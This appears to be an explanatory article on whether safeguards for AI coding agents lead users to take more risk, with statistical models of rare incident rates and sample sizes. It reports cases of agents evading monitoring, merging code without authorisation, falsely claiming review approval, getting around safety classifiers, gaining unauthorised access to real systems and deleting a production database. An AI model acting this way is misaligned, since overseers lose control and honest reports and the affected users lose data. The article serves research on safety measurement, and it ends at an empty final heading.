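# Measuring whether safeguards make users of AI agents take more risk when serious harm is rare

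## What is risk compensation, and how would it appear in the use of AI agents?

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safeguard makes an activity seem safer. The textbook example is a driver who goes faster because the car has seat belts. Economists and safety engineers have argued since the 1970s about how much this behavior reduces the benefit of safety equipment. The same question now applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that act through tools, for example by running commands, changing files or sending messages. The companies that build agents add safeguards, which are product features that stop or limit harmful actions. Users who know about a safeguard may watch the agent less closely, which would offset some of the protection the safeguard provides.

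### Coding agents and their safeguards

Most of the public data on how people supervise agents concerns coding agents. A coding agent connects a language model to a programmer's computer. The user types a request, the model proposes an action, and software on the computer carries it out and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next action. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit security organisation, lists what these tools do on their own: run shell commands, install packages, edit files, access the network and push code to repositories. A session is one continuous piece of such work.

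The simplest safeguard is the permission prompt, in which the agent shows the user the action it is about to take and waits for an answer. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. A prompt protects only users who read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts, which suggests that many don't read them.

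A sandbox is a boundary around the agent's commands that the operating system enforces, so it works without the user's attention. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the manual for the coding agent Codex, distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask. By default, Codex can write only inside the current workspace and cannot reach the network from the user's machine. A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, and because commands that stay inside it can run without a prompt, it also reduces how often the user has to make a decision. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* gives both as reasons for using one.

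In an automated action check, a second AI model approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier does this for shell commands and other actions that could do real damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in a test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier let 17% through.

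Most of the harm that occurs in a session is minor. In a study of flagged sessions, Anthropic graded harm from 0 to 10, where 0 is a fully reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 is damage on the level of deleting rows from a production database (the live one that a business runs on), and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as a leak of all its source code. Whether an action is reversible depends on the circumstances as much as on the command. A deleted file can be restored if an older copy exists, for example in version control, but a backup can't undo the leak of a secret. A serious irreversible incident is an agent action that does large damage that can't be fully undone. Deleting a production database that has no backup would count, but deleting it an hour after a complete backup probably would not.

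### Peltzman's drivers

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, made the idea famous. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he compared how many lives engineers thought car safety devices could save with what had happened to the US highway death rate after the first federal rules of 1966, which required seat belts and other equipment. He estimated how many people would have died without the rules and compared that with how many did. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls that the comparison showed no benefit, because the rules had led to more accidents that were less harmful on average, and the number of drivers killed did not change.

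Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, explains risk compensation as a trade-off between a quick trip and a safe one. A more crash-resistant car makes speed less dangerous, so the motorist drives faster and gives up part of the added safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as placing more trust in an AI system than it warrants. Risk compensation is different because people can take more risk even when their beliefs about a safeguard are accurate.

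Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, distinguish two effects of seat belts. The direct effect is a lower chance of dying in a given accident. The indirect effect is more accidents, because belted drivers take less care. The offset is the share of a safeguard's expected reduction in harm that is lost because users change their behaviour.

Researchers have disputed the size of the offset on the roads ever since. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) found Peltzman's conclusions unwarranted. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) found some offsetting behaviour but a much larger engineering benefit. Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence of compensation in US data from 1983 to 1997, while Keeler found some support for the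 hypothesis in county data from 1970 and 1980.

### What compensation looks like with an agent

Supervising an agent, like driving slowly, takes time but reduces danger. A safeguard that reduces the danger in another way therefore makes supervision less worth the time. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee agents, found that participants weighed oversight in roughly this way. They adjusted it to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI, and repeated success made further checking seem less valuable.

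The most visible form of compensation is a change of setting, when a user who used to approve each action lets the agent run without asking. Anthropic describes the classifier in its auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had turned all prompts off, but arguably a regression for people who had been reviewing every action carefully. Harm falls if only the first group adopts auto mode, but some of that reduction is lost if careful reviewers switch to it too.

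Users can also compensate without changing any settings. Some users in *Looks Fine to Me* stayed nominally involved but checked only surface signs, such as whether the agent had finished or whether the application ran. Developers may compensate too. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), a paper on authorisation in multi-agent systems, argues that easy rollback may tempt developers to let agents guess more and fail more often, since the system quietly repairs the errors. The paper bases this argument on incentives and does not measure how developers behave.

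A drop in supervision after a new safeguard is not always risk compensation. Some safeguards are designed to take over decisions from the user. OpenAI's Auto-review, for example, hands approval decisions to a separate agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex sessions in this mode stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode. Default settings can also reduce supervision. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began to start new Claude Code sessions in auto mode on several of its plans, so users who had never chosen a setting moved to less supervision without making any judgement about risk. The effect on harm may be the same as if they had chosen it, but the rise in unsupervised work is not evidence of how users respond to feeling safer.

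### A model of the harm rate

A simple mixture formula is enough to show how a safeguard and a change in behaviour combine:

H = q × rA + (1 − q) × rM

H is the overall rate of serious irreversible incidents per session. The auto-approve rate, q, is the share of sessions in which the agent acts without asking the user to approve each action. The harm rates in auto-approved and manually approved sessions are rA and rM, respectively. The auto-approve rate differs from the 97% approval rate above, which covers only the prompts that users see. Someone who turns prompts off raises q and no longer counts toward the approval rate.

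In a hypothetical example, one session in five is auto-approved, so q = 0.2. Auto-approved sessions produce 6 serious irreversible incidents per million, and manually approved sessions produce 2. The overall rate is then H = 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8 per million.

A company then adds a safeguard that halves rA to 3. If users don't change their behavior, H falls to 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, an expected reduction of 0.6. But if users respond to the safeguard by auto-approving twice as often, q rises to 0.4 and H is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4. The extra auto-approval cancels 0.2 of the expected 0.6 reduction, so the offset is one third.

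| Situation | q | rA | rM | H per million sessions | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguard | 0.2 | 6 | 2 | 2.8 | – |
| Safeguard, same behaviour | 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 2.2 | none |
| Safeguard, q doubles | 0.4 | 3 | 2 | 2.4 | one third |
| Safeguard, q quadruples | 0.8 | 3 | 2 | 2.8 | all of it |
| Safeguard, every session auto-approved | 1.0 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 | four thirds |

With a partial offset, the safeguard still lowers harm, but by less than its designers expected. With a full offset, harm returns to its original level, which in the example requires q to rise to 0.8. If q rises further, harm is greater than it would have been without the safeguard. Peltzman found a full offset for drivers. Even then, people gain something, because drivers get faster trips, and users of agents get more work done, at the old level of danger.

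A little algebra shows what drives the result. Write q₀ and q₁ for the auto-approve rate before and after the safeguard, and rA′ for the new harm rate of auto-approved sessions. Then:

offset = (q₁ − q₀) × (rA′ − rM) ÷ [q₀ × (rA − rA′)]

The numerator is the harm added by the extra auto-approved sessions, and the denominator is the reduction in harm the safeguard would have achieved if behaviour had not changed. Even a large shift to auto-approval adds little harm if the safeguard has brought the harm rate in auto-approved sessions, rA′, close to the rate in manually approved ones, rM. If rA′ falls below rM, the numerator becomes negative and more auto-approval reduces harm. This is a realistic possibility, because among sessions flagged for review, Anthropic found serious unintended harm less often in auto mode than under manual approval.

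The formula assumes that a session which moves from manual to automatic approval takes on the harm rate of the other auto-approved sessions. This assumption fails if users hand over their easiest work first. The formula also holds rM fixed, so it doesn't account for users who keep manual approval but stop reading the prompts. In the example, if rM rose from 2 to 2.25 while the auto-approve rate q stayed at 0.2, H would also rise to 2.4, giving the same offset of one third.

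H is also a rate per session, and a safer agent may attract more use. If H falls from 2.8 to 2.4 but the number of sessions grows by more than about 17%, the total number of incidents rises.

### Why analysts watch behaviour instead of harm

The auto-approve rate is easy to observe because it is in the product's telemetry, the usage data that software collects automatically. According to OpenAI, Codex can log the approval policy at the start of each conversation and whether each tool decision came from the user or the configuration. This logging is off by default, but a team that turns it on can get q by counting the logged decisions.

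H is much harder to observe. The damage often comes to light later and outside the product, and a command that deletes the wrong database is logged as successful. Even if every incident were recorded, the counts would be small and would vary considerably by chance. At a true rate of 2.8 per million, a million sessions would produce no incidents about 6% of the time and five or more about 15% of the time. So a company that saw four incidents one month and one the next would have learned very little about its safeguard.

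Statisticians describe this difficulty with two probabilities, the false-alarm rate and statistical power. The false-alarm rate is the probability that a study finds a change when nothing has changed, and researchers commonly set it at 5%. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists, so a study with 80% power would miss such an effect one time in five. Lowering the false-alarm rate also lowers the power, unless the study collects more data. At 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, and treating sessions as independent, about eighty sessions in each group are enough to detect a rise in q from 0.2 to 0.4. Detecting a fall in H from 2.8 to 2.4 per million takes hundreds of millions of sessions in each group.

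Because q is frequent and measurable, it could serve as a proxy for rare harm, but only if a change in q predicts a change in harm. Medical trials use a proxy when they measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes; medical statisticians call such a measure a surrogate endpoint. In the example, suppose q doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 after the launch of a safeguard. If the safeguard halved rA as intended, harm has fallen from 2.8 to 2.4 per million. If the safeguard only reassured people, rA is still 6 and harm has risen to 3.6. The telemetry on q is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether harm rose or fell.

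## How often do AI agents cause serious irreversible harm?

No company has published the rate of serious irreversible incidents in its customers' sessions, so the 2.8 per million in the example is an assumption. Companies and researchers have published several related counts, but averaging them would not produce a base rate because they differ in the unit of use, how bad an event must be to be included, and whose agents they cover.

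### Actions, sessions and user-months

An action is a single tool call, such as one shell command. A session contains many actions, and a user-month is everything one person does with an agent in a month. If a session in the example lasts an hour and contains 50 actions, 2.8 incidents per million sessions equals one incident in about 18 million actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which is about 87 one-hour sessions a month. At that level of use, the rate equals one incident in about 4,100 user-months, so a company with 1,000 such developers should expect about three incidents a year.

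Rates of harm per session, per action and per user-month describe the same danger, but they can change by different amounts when behaviour changes. Suppose auto-approval leads people to hand over jobs that are twice as long, so that they do the same work in half as many sessions. The number of incidents stays the same, but the rate per session doubles. The rate per action avoids this problem, but it falls if a new model runs more harmless read-only commands to reach the same result, even though nobody is safer. The rate per user-month avoids both errors, but it rises and falls with how much people use the agent. An analyst measuring a safeguard's effect should check that the result is the same in at least two units.

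### Where to draw the line on severity

A cut-off of 7 on Anthropic's 0-to-10 harm scale includes deleted production database rows that a competent team could restore from a backup. A vendor that counted only harms scored 10 could go a long time without seeing a case.

Lower cut-offs for what counts as serious give far higher rates. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of them and severe cases of overselling success in about 2%. In some of these sessions, the agent merged code into a project's main branch without authorisation or falsely claimed that a review agent had approved it. Two percent is 20,000 per million sessions, about 7,000 times the harm rate in the example. But "severe" here describes the agent's behaviour, which can be very bad without destroying anything.

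Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a much lower figure for misbehaviour, but it counts completions rather than sessions. A completion is one response from the model, and a session contains many. In monitoring of the company's internal use, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the monitoring found no overtly malicious actions. If each session had 50 completions and misbehaviour were spread evenly among them, 0.01% of completions would be about 0.5% of sessions. That is a quarter of the 2% figure, rather than one 200th, before any allowance for the different models and the different behaviours that the two studies looked for.

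### What companies have counted

OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its own staff use, and in March 2026 it released results from the first five months. The monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of individual agent runs) in that time, according to the technology news site IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them tests in which staff tried to provoke bad behaviour. No conversation outside these tests reached the highest severity level. If the monitor covered 20 million trajectories, there were about 50 moderate alerts per million. The rate without the tests would be lower, but OpenAI has not published it.

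OpenAI designed the highest severity level to catch serious misalignment, such as an agent that schemes coherently against its users. A monitor that looks for bad intentions could miss an accident, such as an agent wiping a database because it misread a file path, or rate it as moderate. A count of zero at the highest level is therefore weak evidence about accidental data loss.

Anthropic's largest count comes from a search for one kind of incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations during security tests. Anthropic found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In September, it reported a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access,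 and Claude then reviewed those. The search confirmed the three known incidents and a fourth that Anthropic had found in August, but found no others as severe. One of the four incidents consisted of four separate runs against the same target, so the total is four incidents or seven runs.

The 481 million transcripts came from evaluations, training runs and other logs, not customer traffic. All four incidents happened in tests that one outside partner built, where a configuration error had left internet access open. The models in these tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic includes in its products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

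Four incidents in 481 million is about 0.008 per million. But the first pass found no sign of internet access in 98% of the transcripts, and without that access a model can't break into anyone's systems over the internet. The July scan covered only security tests in which Anthropic believed the model could have had access, and found three incidents in 141,000, or 21 per million. That rate is about 2,500 times higher, for almost the same set of incidents. A useful denominator counts opportunities for harm. For coding agents, those would be sessions in which the agent holds credentials that would let it destroy something valuable, but a vendor can't easily identify those sessions.

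Even a well-chosen rate from tests would not carry over to customers. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable situations in real use. All six models they studied did worse in the evaluations, so tests might overstate how often agents misbehave with customers. But tests might also understate the harm, because a test environment seldom contains anything of value and the same mistake usually does less damage there. No one has measured both errors for serious irreversible incidents.

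Anthropic has also published a figure that covers customers, but it counts actions that seem irreversible, whether or not they caused harm. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which customers use to build their own agents. About 0.8% of these actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The email can't be unsent, but in most cases the user presumably wanted it sent. If 0.8% also held for the earlier example's sessions of 50 actions, a million sessions would contain 400,000 irreversible actions and 2.8 serious incidents, so only about one irreversible action in 140,000 would do serious damage.

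The 0.8% figure is rough. Claude assigned the labels, which don't separate real work from tests or show whether an action was only simulated. Anthropic can't reliably link API calls into sessions, so the share of sessions with at least one irreversible action is unknown. If these actions were scattered at random across calls, about a third of 50-call sessions would include at least one. The share would be far smaller if most of them came from a few customers whose agents send email all day.

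The published counts, converted to a common scale, differ by a factor of more than two million:

| Source | Unit | Event | Events per million units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Real coding session | Severe monitor evasion (overselling success is about as frequent) | about 20,000 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | API tool call | Action appears irreversible | about 8,000 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Monitored completion | Working around a classifier or permission check | under 100 |
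| OpenAI, in IT Brief UK | Internal trajectory (20 million assumed) | Moderate alert, tests included | about 50 |
| Anthropic, July 2026 scan | Security-test transcript with possible internet access | Unauthorised access to a real system | 21 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 scan | Evaluation, training or other log | Unauthorised access to a real system | 0.008 |

None of the rows gives H, the rate of serious irreversible incidents per customer session.

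### What a count of zero can rule out

A count of zero does not mean that the rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate can plausibly be. Suppose that each of n trajectories has the same small probability p of containing an incident, independently of the others. The probability of seeing none at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a run of n trajectories without an incident would happen only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−np) = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0, so

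p ≈ 3/n

If AI agents cause no serious irreversible harm in n independent runs, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of such harm is about 3/n per run. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no such harm in n runs would be less than one in twenty.

With an assumed 20 million trajectories, OpenAI's zero at the highest level gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 20 million, or 0.15 per million. That seems to exclude the example's rate of 2.8 per million, at which 20 million trajectories would have produced about 56 incidents. But the bound applies only to events that the monitor would have flagged at that level. If the monitor flags a fraction s of all serious irreversible incidents, the bound on their true rate becomes 3/(n × s):

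| Share of serious incidents flagged at the top level | Upper bound per million trajectories |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 1.5 |
| 5% | 3.0 |

At 5%, the clean record is compatible with the example's 2.8 per million. In OpenAI's only published check on s, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, and a monitor may well do better on conspicuous cases. OpenAI also did not say whether any of those reports involved data loss.

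It is also doubtful that the trajectories are independent. Thousands may come from the same few engineers working on the same code with the same backups, and these add less information than thousands of unrelated ones. The effective sample size would then be below 20 million, and the bound would be higher. Anthropic's four incidents also aren't independent, since they all trace back to one partner's tests, so they are closer to one independent event than to four.

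The rule is equally useful for judging small records with no serious incidents. A company whose developers have run 100,000 sessions without a serious incident can conclude only that its rate is probably below 30 per million, which is more than ten times the rate in the example. It would need about 1.1 million sessions without a serious incident to lower that bound to 2.8 per million.

### Why press reports don't give a rate

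Much of what the public knows about agents destroying data comes from individual stories. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage. The founder, Jer Crane, said that three months of reservations were gone, but the company recovered its data two days after the deletion. A researcher would have classified the case as a serious irreversible incident on the first day, but might not have by the end of the week.

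Other cases are harder to check. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* covers a developer's claim from September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The claim comes from a Reddit post that is no longer online. If the developer had a recent copy of the files, the deletion was not a serious irreversible harm.

A well-documented case proves that a kind of harm can happen with a product people use, but it can't show how often, because nobody knows how many sessions agents ran in total. Two reported losses in a year would mean a rate of 2 per million if agents had run a million sessions and 2 per billion if they had run a billion, and both rates assume that every loss was reported. Public registers also lack usage figures. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI systems, lists incidents and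 the number of press reports about each, but not how much people used the system.

Trends in press reports are as hard to interpret as the number of reports. Anthropic found that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Reports of lost data could double over the same period even if the risk per session stayed the same. They could also rise because journalists have become more interested in agents, or fall because journalists no longer consider deleted databases newsworthy.

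### Incidents that surface late or never

Even a company that holds all the logs can miss incidents. The automated search Anthropic used to choose transcripts for its July scan missed a set of tests that also had internet access. The company found the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and those transcripts contained the fourth incident, which had happened in January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* points out that legal duties to report serious incidents begin only when a company knows of one, so reporting laws alone would not have revealed this case sooner. Anthropic also tested one of its monitors on the incidents and found that it would probably have missed one, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

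The people affected by an agent's action may not notice it either. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records. The tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them, which kept it from doing harm but also from being noticed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

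Delays in discovering incidents distort comparisons over time by making recent sessions look safer than old ones. Suppose half of all serious incidents are discovered within three months and nearly all within a year. A company that launches a safeguard, waits three months and compares the new sessions with sessions from a year earlier will see the incident rate fall by more than half, even if the safeguard does nothing. It can correct for this by counting, in both groups, only incidents discovered within a fixed time of the session, say 90 days. But this further reduces an already tiny number of incidents, and it works only if the safeguard doesn't change how quickly incidents are discovered.

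That last condition is a problem for the study of risk compensation. A user who approves each action is likely to see a bad deletion as it happens, while a user who lets the agent run may never connect a missing file with last week's session. Suppose that users notice and report 90% of serious incidents in manually approved sessions but only 30% in auto-approved ones. The reported rate in the example before the safeguard is then 0.2 × 6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 per million, against a true rate of 2.8. If the safeguard only reassures people and q doubles to 0.4, the true rate rises to 3.6, but the reported rate is still 0.4 × 6 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. Harm has risen by more than a quarter, but the reported rate is the same, and collecting data from more sessions would not reveal the increase.

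## How many sessions would it take to detect a change in harm?

Suppose a vendor solved the recording problem and learned of every serious irreversible incident in its customers' sessions. It could then give a safeguard to a random half of its users and compare the harm rates of the two halves. Detecting a moderate change in harm takes several hundred incidents, which means hundreds of millions of sessions at the rates in the running example.

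### The events formula

This calculation assumes that the two groups run the same number of sessions. Incident counts vary by chance, and if incidents are rare and independent, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A count that averages 100 therefore has a standard deviation of 10, or 10% of the mean, while a count that averages 4 has a standard deviation of 2, or 50%. The relative precision of a measured harm rate thus depends on the number of incidents rather than the number of sessions. A hundred incidents in ten million sessions give the harm rate with the same relative precision as a hundred incidents in ten billion sessions.

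The rate ratio, R, is the harm rate with the safeguard divided by the harm rate without it. Statisticians usually work with its natural logarithm, ln R, which is zero when the two rates are equal. If the expected numbers of incidents are E₁ with the safeguard and E₀ without it, the variance of the estimated ln R is about 1/E₁ + 1/E₀. If D is the total, E₁ + E₀, and there are equal numbers of sessions with and without the safeguard, then E₀ = D/(1 + R) and E₁ = D × R/(1 + R), so the variance is about (1 + R)² ÷ (D × R).

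A study has the intended power when the true ln R lies zα/2 + zβ standard deviations from zero. Solving for D gives the total number of incidents the study needs across both groups:

D ≈ (zα/2 + zβ)² × (1 + R)² ÷ (R × (ln R)²)

Here α is the false-alarm rate and β is the probability of missing a real effect, so the power is 1 − β. The two z values (the α/2 and β are subscripts) come from the normal curve. For a two-sided 5% test, which looks for both increases and decreases, zα/2 is 1.96, the number of standard deviations from zero an estimate must be to count as significant. For 80% power, zβ is 0.84. Without this extra margin, a study would reach significance only half the time. The square of the sum of the two z values is 7.85. Cundill and Alexander (2015), in *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions*, derive a more general formula that reduces to this one for Poisson counts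 and groups of equal size.

Each group needs D ÷ (r × (1 + R)) sessions, where r is the harm rate without the safeguard. The denominator is the average number of incidents from two sessions, one in each group.

| Rate ratio R | Change in harm | Total incidents | Sessions per group, r = 1 in 100,000 | Sessions per group, r = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls by half | 74 | 4.9 million | 49 million |
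| 0.8 | Falls by 20% | 640 | 35 million | 355 million |
| 1.2 | Rises by 20% | 950 | 43 million | 433 million |
| 1.1 | Rises by 10% | 3,460 | 165 million | 1.65 billion |

The number of incidents needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of ln R, so halving the size of the effect roughly quadruples that number. A vendor that wants to detect a 10% rise in harm has to wait for nearly four times as many incidents as one looking for a 20% rise.

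The incident column is the same for every product, but the session columns depend on a base rate that nobody has published. A vendor can plan a study without knowing that rate by fixing the number of incidents in advance and running the study until it reaches that number. The same arithmetic applies to HIV prevention trials. Dunn and Glidden (2015), in *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis*, cite a calculation that a trial would need 844 infections to show that a new preventive drug is less than 25% worse than the current one. At about 2 infections per 100 people per year, the trial would have to follow roughly 19,000 participants for an average of two years, which they call infeasible.

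The formula uses a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when there are very few incidents. Cundill and Alexander show that with five expected events, the approximated cumulative probabilities can be off by almost 12 percentage points. The error matters little at the counts in the table. In their simulations of Poisson data, sample sizes from this kind of formula gave about the intended power, or slightly more.

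The targets of 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate are a matter of judgement. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend at least 95% power for experiments on whether AI helps people do harm, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks for a false-alarm rate of 0.5% when a study makes a new causal claim. Raising power to 95% increases the number of incidents needed by about two thirds, as does lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, and doing both multiplies it by 2.5. For a vendor checking whether a safeguard has backfired, the case for higher power seems stronger than the case for a lower false-alarm rate, because a false alarm causes some delay, while missing an increase in harm means customers lose data.

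### Sample sizes for the running example

The table applies the formula to the running example, in which q is the auto-approve rate, at 80% power and a two-sided 5% test:

| Comparison | Rates per million | R | Total incidents | Sessions per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard that only reassures | 2.8 and 3.6 | 1.29 | 505 | 79 million |
| Safeguard, same behaviour | 2.8 and 2.2 | 0.79 | 550 | 110 million |
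| Safeguard, q doubles | 2.8 and 2.4 | 0.86 | 1,330 | 256 million |
| The offset itself | 2.2 and 2.4 | 1.09 | 4,150 | 900 million |

Risk compensation makes the safeguard less effective and also harder to evaluate. An analyst who planned the study around the fall to 2.2 that the designers expected would collect 110 million sessions per group. Detecting the smaller fall that actually occurs takes 256 million per group, so the study would have about a 45% chance of detecting it.

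At the earlier estimate of 87 one-hour sessions per user per month, two groups of 256 million sessions each amount to 5.9 million user-months, or about half a million people using the agent for a year. A large vendor could perhaps reach that, but very few of its customers could, so a company that wants to know whether a safeguard has made its own developers safer won't find out by counting serious incidents among them.

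A vendor that already has a long record of sessions without the safeguard needs fewer new sessions. If it knew the old rate of 2.8 exactly, the new group would need 138 million sessions instead of 256 million. A longer record can't reduce that number further, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the new group. However, the older sessions probably involved different models and tasks, so the vendor can no longer attribute the whole difference in harm rates to the safeguard.

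The offset is much harder to detect than the net change. An ordinary experiment compares users with and without the safeguard, so it can't measure what the rate of harm would be with the safeguard if users' behaviour stayed the same (2.2). To measure that rate, the vendor needs a group that has the safeguard without knowing it.

Medical researchers have faced the same problem with pre-exposure prophylaxis, a drug people take to avoid catching HIV. In a placebo-controlled trial, participants don't know whether they have the drug, so the two groups have no reason to behave differently. Dunn and Glidden point out that comparing the groups in such a trial measures the drug's biological effect and can't show risk compensation. An open-label trial, in which participants know what they are taking, measures the combined effect of the drug and any change in behaviour. One such trial, PROUD, randomly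 assigned 544 people to get the drug immediately or a year later.

A test of the offset on AI agents would combine the two designs in three groups: users without the safeguard, users who know they have it, and users who have it without knowing. This is feasible for a check that runs in the background, although users may notice it once it blocks something. A vendor can't conceal a move to automatic approval, because users would see the prompts disappear.

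Even 900 million sessions in each of the three groups would only be enough to show that the offset isn't zero. The 95% confidence interval for an offset of one third would run from about 12% to 54%. The vendor would know that users had cancelled some of the protection by taking more risk, but not whether they had cancelled an eighth of it or half.

By contrast, the change in behaviour is easy to detect. The earlier figure of about 80 sessions per group to detect a doubling of q from 0.2 to 0.4 comes from the formula for proportions, 7.85 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ 0.2², which gives 79. It assumes each session comes from a different user. The direct test of net harm needs about three million times as many sessions.

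### Sessions from the same user or company

So far every session has counted as an independent trial, but sessions from one user resemble each other. Someone who turned off prompts on Monday probably has them off on Tuesday. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the required sample:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of sessions per cluster, such as a user or a company, and ρ is the intracluster correlation. ρ is 0 if sessions from the same cluster are no more alike than sessions from different clusters, and 1 if all sessions within a cluster are the same.

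In a month of data on the auto-approve rate, each user contributes 87 sessions. If every user sticks to one setting, ρ is 1 and the design effect is 87. The vendor then needs about 6,900 sessions per group, which still means about 80 users, because the extra sessions from each user add no information. If users switch often enough to bring ρ down to 0.5, the design effect is 44 and 40 users per group are enough. But if administrators choose the setting for a whole company, the company becomes the cluster, and the vendor needs about 80 companies per group, however many people each one employs.

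For serious incidents, ρ is tiny, because even in a careless company almost every session ends without one. But m can be huge. For a rare event, ρ is roughly the average rate multiplied by the square of the relative spread between companies (the standard deviation of their rates divided by the mean). Suppose that the relative spread is 1, which would mean that some companies have several times the average risk and others almost none. At an average of 2.6 incidents per million sessions, ρ is then 0.0000026. If each company contributes 500,000 sessions, about a year's work for 480 developers, the design effect is

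1 + 499,999 × 0.0000026 ≈ 2.3

Clustering raises the requirement from 256 million sessions per group to about 590 million, from nearly 1,200 companies. Cundill and Alexander's formula for counts that vary more than Poisson counts gives almost the same answer. If each company had 10,000 sessions, the design effect would be only 1.03. Clustering matters for rare harm when companies are large enough that the expected number of incidents at each is one or more.

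The correction applies when a whole company gets the safeguard or goes without it. Giving the safeguard to only some users in each company would cancel most of the differences between companies, but colleagues share configuration files and advice, so users without the safeguard may pick up the habits of those who have it. The AI trial guidelines above recommend randomising at the level where people influence each other, which for coding agents is often the team or company.

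Incidents can also cluster within a company because one causes the next. If a faulty script deletes three databases, the count rises by three, but the incidents are not independent evidence. *Event‐Driven Type Design for Clinical Trials With Recurrent Events* raises this problem for medical trials that run until they reach a fixed number of events. Events in the same patient are usually correlated, so the Poisson assumption behind these designs may be too strong. A vendor can guard against this by counting incidents with a common cause only once, as long as it sets the rule before looking at the results.

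*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) simulated 5,000 software teams, most of which adopted AI tools at different times over a year, and tested how many teams a researcher would need to observe. In the simulation, the tools raised the change failure rate, the share of software releases that fail in production, by about 4 percentage points. Although such failures are common, detecting this increase with 89% power took about 48 teams.

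Without AI, each simulated team releases software between about 190 and 930 times a year, depending on its engineering practices, so 48 teams produce at least 9,000 releases. If releases were independent, about 1,500 in each group would be enough to detect a rise from, say, 12% to 16% with the same power. The simulation needs more partly because of the staggered timing and the estimator Alenezi used, and partly because of lasting differences between teams. Testing whether stronger engineering practices changed the size of the effect took 384 teams to reach 91% power. Measuring the offset also takes a large sample, because it too is a difference between two effects. These figures assume ideal conditions, in which every failure is recorded and the date each team adopted AI is known exactly.

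### Why small studies exaggerate

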